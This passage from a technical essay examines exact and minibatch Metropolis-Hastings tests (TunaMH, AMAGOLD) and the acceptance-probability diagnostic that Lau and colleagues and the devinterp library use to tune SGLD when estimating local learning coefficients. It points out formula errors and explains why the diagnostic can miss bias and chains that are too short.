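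Exact minibatch tests exist, but they need more information about the model. Factorised Metropolis-Hastings tests each data point with its own acceptance probability and accepts a move only if every test passes, so it can reject a move at the first failure. In the example, any given move raises the loss on about half the data points, and the probability that all of their tests pass is about e^(−1,073).

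TunaMH, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, requires a bound on how much each data point's term in U can change during the move. Let S be the sum of these bounds. TunaMH draws a random number of data points, on average

χS² + S,

where χ is a setting that trades data for speed. It discards some of the points by a randomised rule and computes the acceptance ratio from the rest. The rule is designed so that detailed balance holds exactly. Compared with the full-data test, TunaMH converges more slowly by at most the factor exp(−1/χ − 2√(log 2/χ)).

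TunaMH does well on small problems. On a two-parameter Gaussian mixture with a million data points, it used an average of 86 points per step. Zhang and colleagues tempered that posterior to nβ = 100, whereas an LLC estimate on a dataset of the same size would use nβ = 72,000. On a 50-feature logistic regression that separates handwritten 7s from 9s, TunaMH used 504 points per step and converged faster than the other methods they tried.

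In the LLC example, the actual changes sum to roughly 2,150, so S is at least that large. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing half the convergence speed of the full-data test would require about 53 million data points per decision. The dataset has only a million, so TunaMH would fall back on the full test. A neural network would also need looser bounds, because one data point's loss can change very quickly in some parts of parameter space.

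Zhang and colleagues proved that any exact test in the class that includes TunaMH needs an average batch of order S² + S to guarantee a fixed fraction of the full test's speed on every target. When the proposal's length is proportional to the posterior's width, S² grows in proportion to nβ, so the required batch grows almost as fast as the dataset. The theorem does not rule out smaller batches for methods that use more knowledge of the target or carry information from one decision to the next.

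### Testing on all the data, but less often

*AMAGOLD* (Zhang, Cooper and De Sa, 2020) keeps the exact test on all the data but applies it only occasionally. The method modifies SGHMC, the stochastic-gradient sampler with momentum. It takes T steps using minibatch gradients, with T = 10 in most of the experiments, and adds up the change in U estimated from these gradients. It then computes the true change in U from all the data and accepts or rejects the whole trajectory based on the difference between the two. Using the same minibatches in reverse order would lead back to the start, so detailed balance holds (in a modified form if the momentum carries over between trajectories). The target distribution is therefore stationary at a fixed step size.

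Zhang and colleagues tested AMAGOLD on a two-layer network with 60,000 data points and minibatches of 2,000. Its test error was between 3.6% and 3.7% at all four settings they tried. SGHMC did about as well at two of them, but its error was about 90% at the two with low friction.

Garriga-Alonso and Fortuin proposed a similar method in *Exact Langevin Dynamics with Stochastic Gradients* (2021). They showed that an acceptance step cannot correct many common versions of SGHMC, because these samplers can never reverse a trajectory, which makes the acceptance probability always zero. Their sampler uses trajectories that can run backwards, and it can postpone the acceptance test for several steps.

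Minibatch gradients add computation beyond the test itself. Their noise changes the energy at every step, and the final test rejects the trajectory if the total change is too large. In the example, suppose a trajectory lasts a quarter of an oscillation in the steep directions. Full-batch HMC needs about five gradients, each a full pass over the data. With minibatch gradients, a 65% acceptance rate requires steps so small that the trajectory takes the equivalent of about 218 passes. This figure again doesn't depend on the minibatch size.

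Minibatches compare even worse with full-batch HMC when trajectories are longer, because at a fixed acceptance rate the data needed per trajectory grows with the square of its length for minibatches and only in proportion to its length for full-batch HMC. *The Fundamental Incompatibility of Scalable Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Naive Data Subsampling* (Betancourt, 2015) makes the general argument that HMC is efficient because its trajectories explore coherently over long distances, and that subsampling the data destroys this coherence.

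The word "naive" in the title matters because less noisy gradients change the result. In a linear regression with 1,000 inputs, subtracting each minibatch's gradient at w*, as SGLDFP does, would reduce the noise variance about 72-fold. The trajectory would then need about three passes over the data instead of 218, plus the final test, for a total similar to that of full-batch HMC. Longer trajectories would still be at a disadvantage, and in a singular model the subtraction becomes less effective as the chain moves away from w*.

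Johndrow, Pillai and Smith argued more generally in *No Free Lunch for Approximate MCMC* (2020) that subsampling often cannot improve performance much, because a chain that uses less data per step tends to need more steps. Their argument, which uses standard convergence results, doesn't rule out gains from special structure, such as good proxies.

Work from 2026 has not removed this obstacle. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies* (2026) says that HMC with stochastic gradients can still require a lot of computation because the accept-reject step uses the full-data energy. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) attributes the bias of fixed-step SGLD to both discretisation and minibatch noise, and *HyperMC* (2026) offers a way to tune SGLD and related samplers. None of the LLC experiments described so far used a minibatch acceptance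 test. Lau and colleagues considered adding one to SGLD but judged it usually ineffective or inefficient.

### The acceptance probability as a warning

Lau and colleagues use the acceptance probability only to tune SGLD's step size, aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. To save computation, they recommend calculating the probability for about one step in twenty.

The appendix that explains this contains several errors, which also appear in the earlier paper by Furman and Lau. The acceptance formula swaps the two posterior densities, putting the old point's in the numerator, although the proposal densities are in the right places. The appendix also gives log π as nβL_n, without the minus sign. Taken literally, that would undo the swap but make the proposals drift towards higher loss. The advice on step size is also reversed, with a larger step recommended when acceptance is below the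 range and a smaller one when it is above. Low acceptance means that the numerical error is large, so increasing the step size would push an unstable chain further towards divergence.

Swapping only the posterior densities would make the diagnostic useless. In the correct ratio, the change in U nearly cancels the proposal terms, leaving only the numerical error, but with the densities swapped it adds to them. In the example with 1,000 directions at εa = 0.1, the average acceptance probability of a converged full-batch chain is about 0.91 with the correct ratio and 0.52 with the swapped densities. Raising the swapped average to 0.9 would take steps thousands of times smaller. At the start of the chain, the swap makes the probability too high, giving 1 for the first step away from w* when the correct value is about 0.29.

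Even with the correct ratio, the diagnostic is not the acceptance rate that MALA would have. In quadratic directions, once a full-batch chain without rejections has converged, a move and its reverse are equally frequent, so the log ratio is symmetric around zero. If it is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation r, the diagnostic averages

½ + exp(r²/2) Φ(−r),

which never falls below ½. It is close to MALA's rate in the recommended range, but not when the steps are much too large. With a million directions at εa = 0.1, MALA would accept fewer than one proposal in 10,000, while the diagnostic would average about 0.55. A value near ½ is therefore already a sign of serious error.

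### The calculation in devinterp

Many researchers estimate LLCs with devinterp, a Python library from the research group Timaeus, which includes this diagnostic. Its code uses the correct ratio and the same step-size convention as SGLD. At each recorded step it does the following:

1. It takes the minibatch loss and gradient that SGLD has just computed, and matches them with the parameters at which SGLD computed them.
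2. It multiplies the loss by nβ and adds the localising term, which gives an estimate of U.
3. It calculates the log density of the move from the previous point to the current one, and of the reverse move. Each density is a Gaussian with variance ε, centred on the end of a gradient step.
4. It subtracts the first log density from the second, adds the previous U minus the current U, exponentiates the result and caps it at 1.

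The code leaves the first entry in each chain's list of results at zero and includes it in the reported average. With 100 draws, this lowers an average of 0.91 to 0.90. If any chain diverges and its loss becomes undefined, so does the average over all chains, which makes the failure obvious. The calculation assumes that successive draws are one SGLD step apart, so it doesn't apply to a chain that records only every tenth step.

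The larger problem is that the two values of U come from different minibatches. The formula in Lau and colleagues' paper uses the full-data loss L_n, but the library reuses the minibatch losses from the SGLD run to avoid extra computation. With a million noisy data points, minibatches of 500 and a typical spread in the loss of 0.71 per data point, the difference between two minibatch losses adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3,200 to the log ratio. An average acceptance probability above 0.9 requires a total standard deviation below about 0.3. The average would therefore stay near ½ however small the user made the step size.

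Noiseless labels reduce the distortion but do not always remove it. For linear regression with 1,000 inputs and a converged chain, the standard deviation is still about 45. It is lower in models with fewer steep directions or more outputs, and near the start of a chain, where every data point's loss is close to zero.

Using all the data at both points solves this problem. With a million data points and minibatches of 500, a dozen full-batch checks would roughly double the computation for a chain of 50,000 steps. Checking one step in twenty would multiply the computation by about 200.

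### What a good acceptance value can hide

Even a full-batch acceptance test mostly fails to detect the bias from minibatch gradients. Minibatch noise affects the test only weakly, by spreading the chain into regions where the numerical error is larger. In the example with 1,000 directions and noisy labels, the average acceptance probability would be 0.9 at a step size of εa ≈ 0.055, where SGLD's estimate of the LLC is about three times too high.

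A small model can also have a large relative error despite a good average. With only one steep direction and εa = 1, ULA overestimates that direction's contribution by a third, yet the diagnostic averages about 0.92, inside the recommended range. With 1,000 equal directions, a similar value corresponds to a bias of only about 2.5%.

The diagnostic cannot detect that a chain is too short. Smaller steps raise the acceptance probability and slow exploration, so the probability is close to 1 for a chain that has hardly moved from w*. Flat directions contribute almost nothing to the log ratio, whether or not the chain has explored them. The DLN chains, for example, ran for at most 0.25% of a relaxation time in those directions, and the diagnostic could not have revealed this. It also cannot detect a valley that the chain never entered, because it measures only the numerical error at points on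 the chain's path.

Lau and colleagues plot the mean acceptance probability of every DLN run. They describe a tail of low values, which they take as a hint of instability, but don't say how large it is. All the networks in a size class shared one step size, and the acceptance probability is sensitive to differences in their curvature. A step size that gives an acceptance probability of 0.90 in one network gives about 0.78 in a network with twice the curvature in every direction and 0.65 in one with four times the curvature. Tuning each run separately would avoid most of this spread but take more work. In the documentation for the *DevInterp* library, van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) warn that LLC estimation is "more of an art than a science" and takes time to get working reliably.
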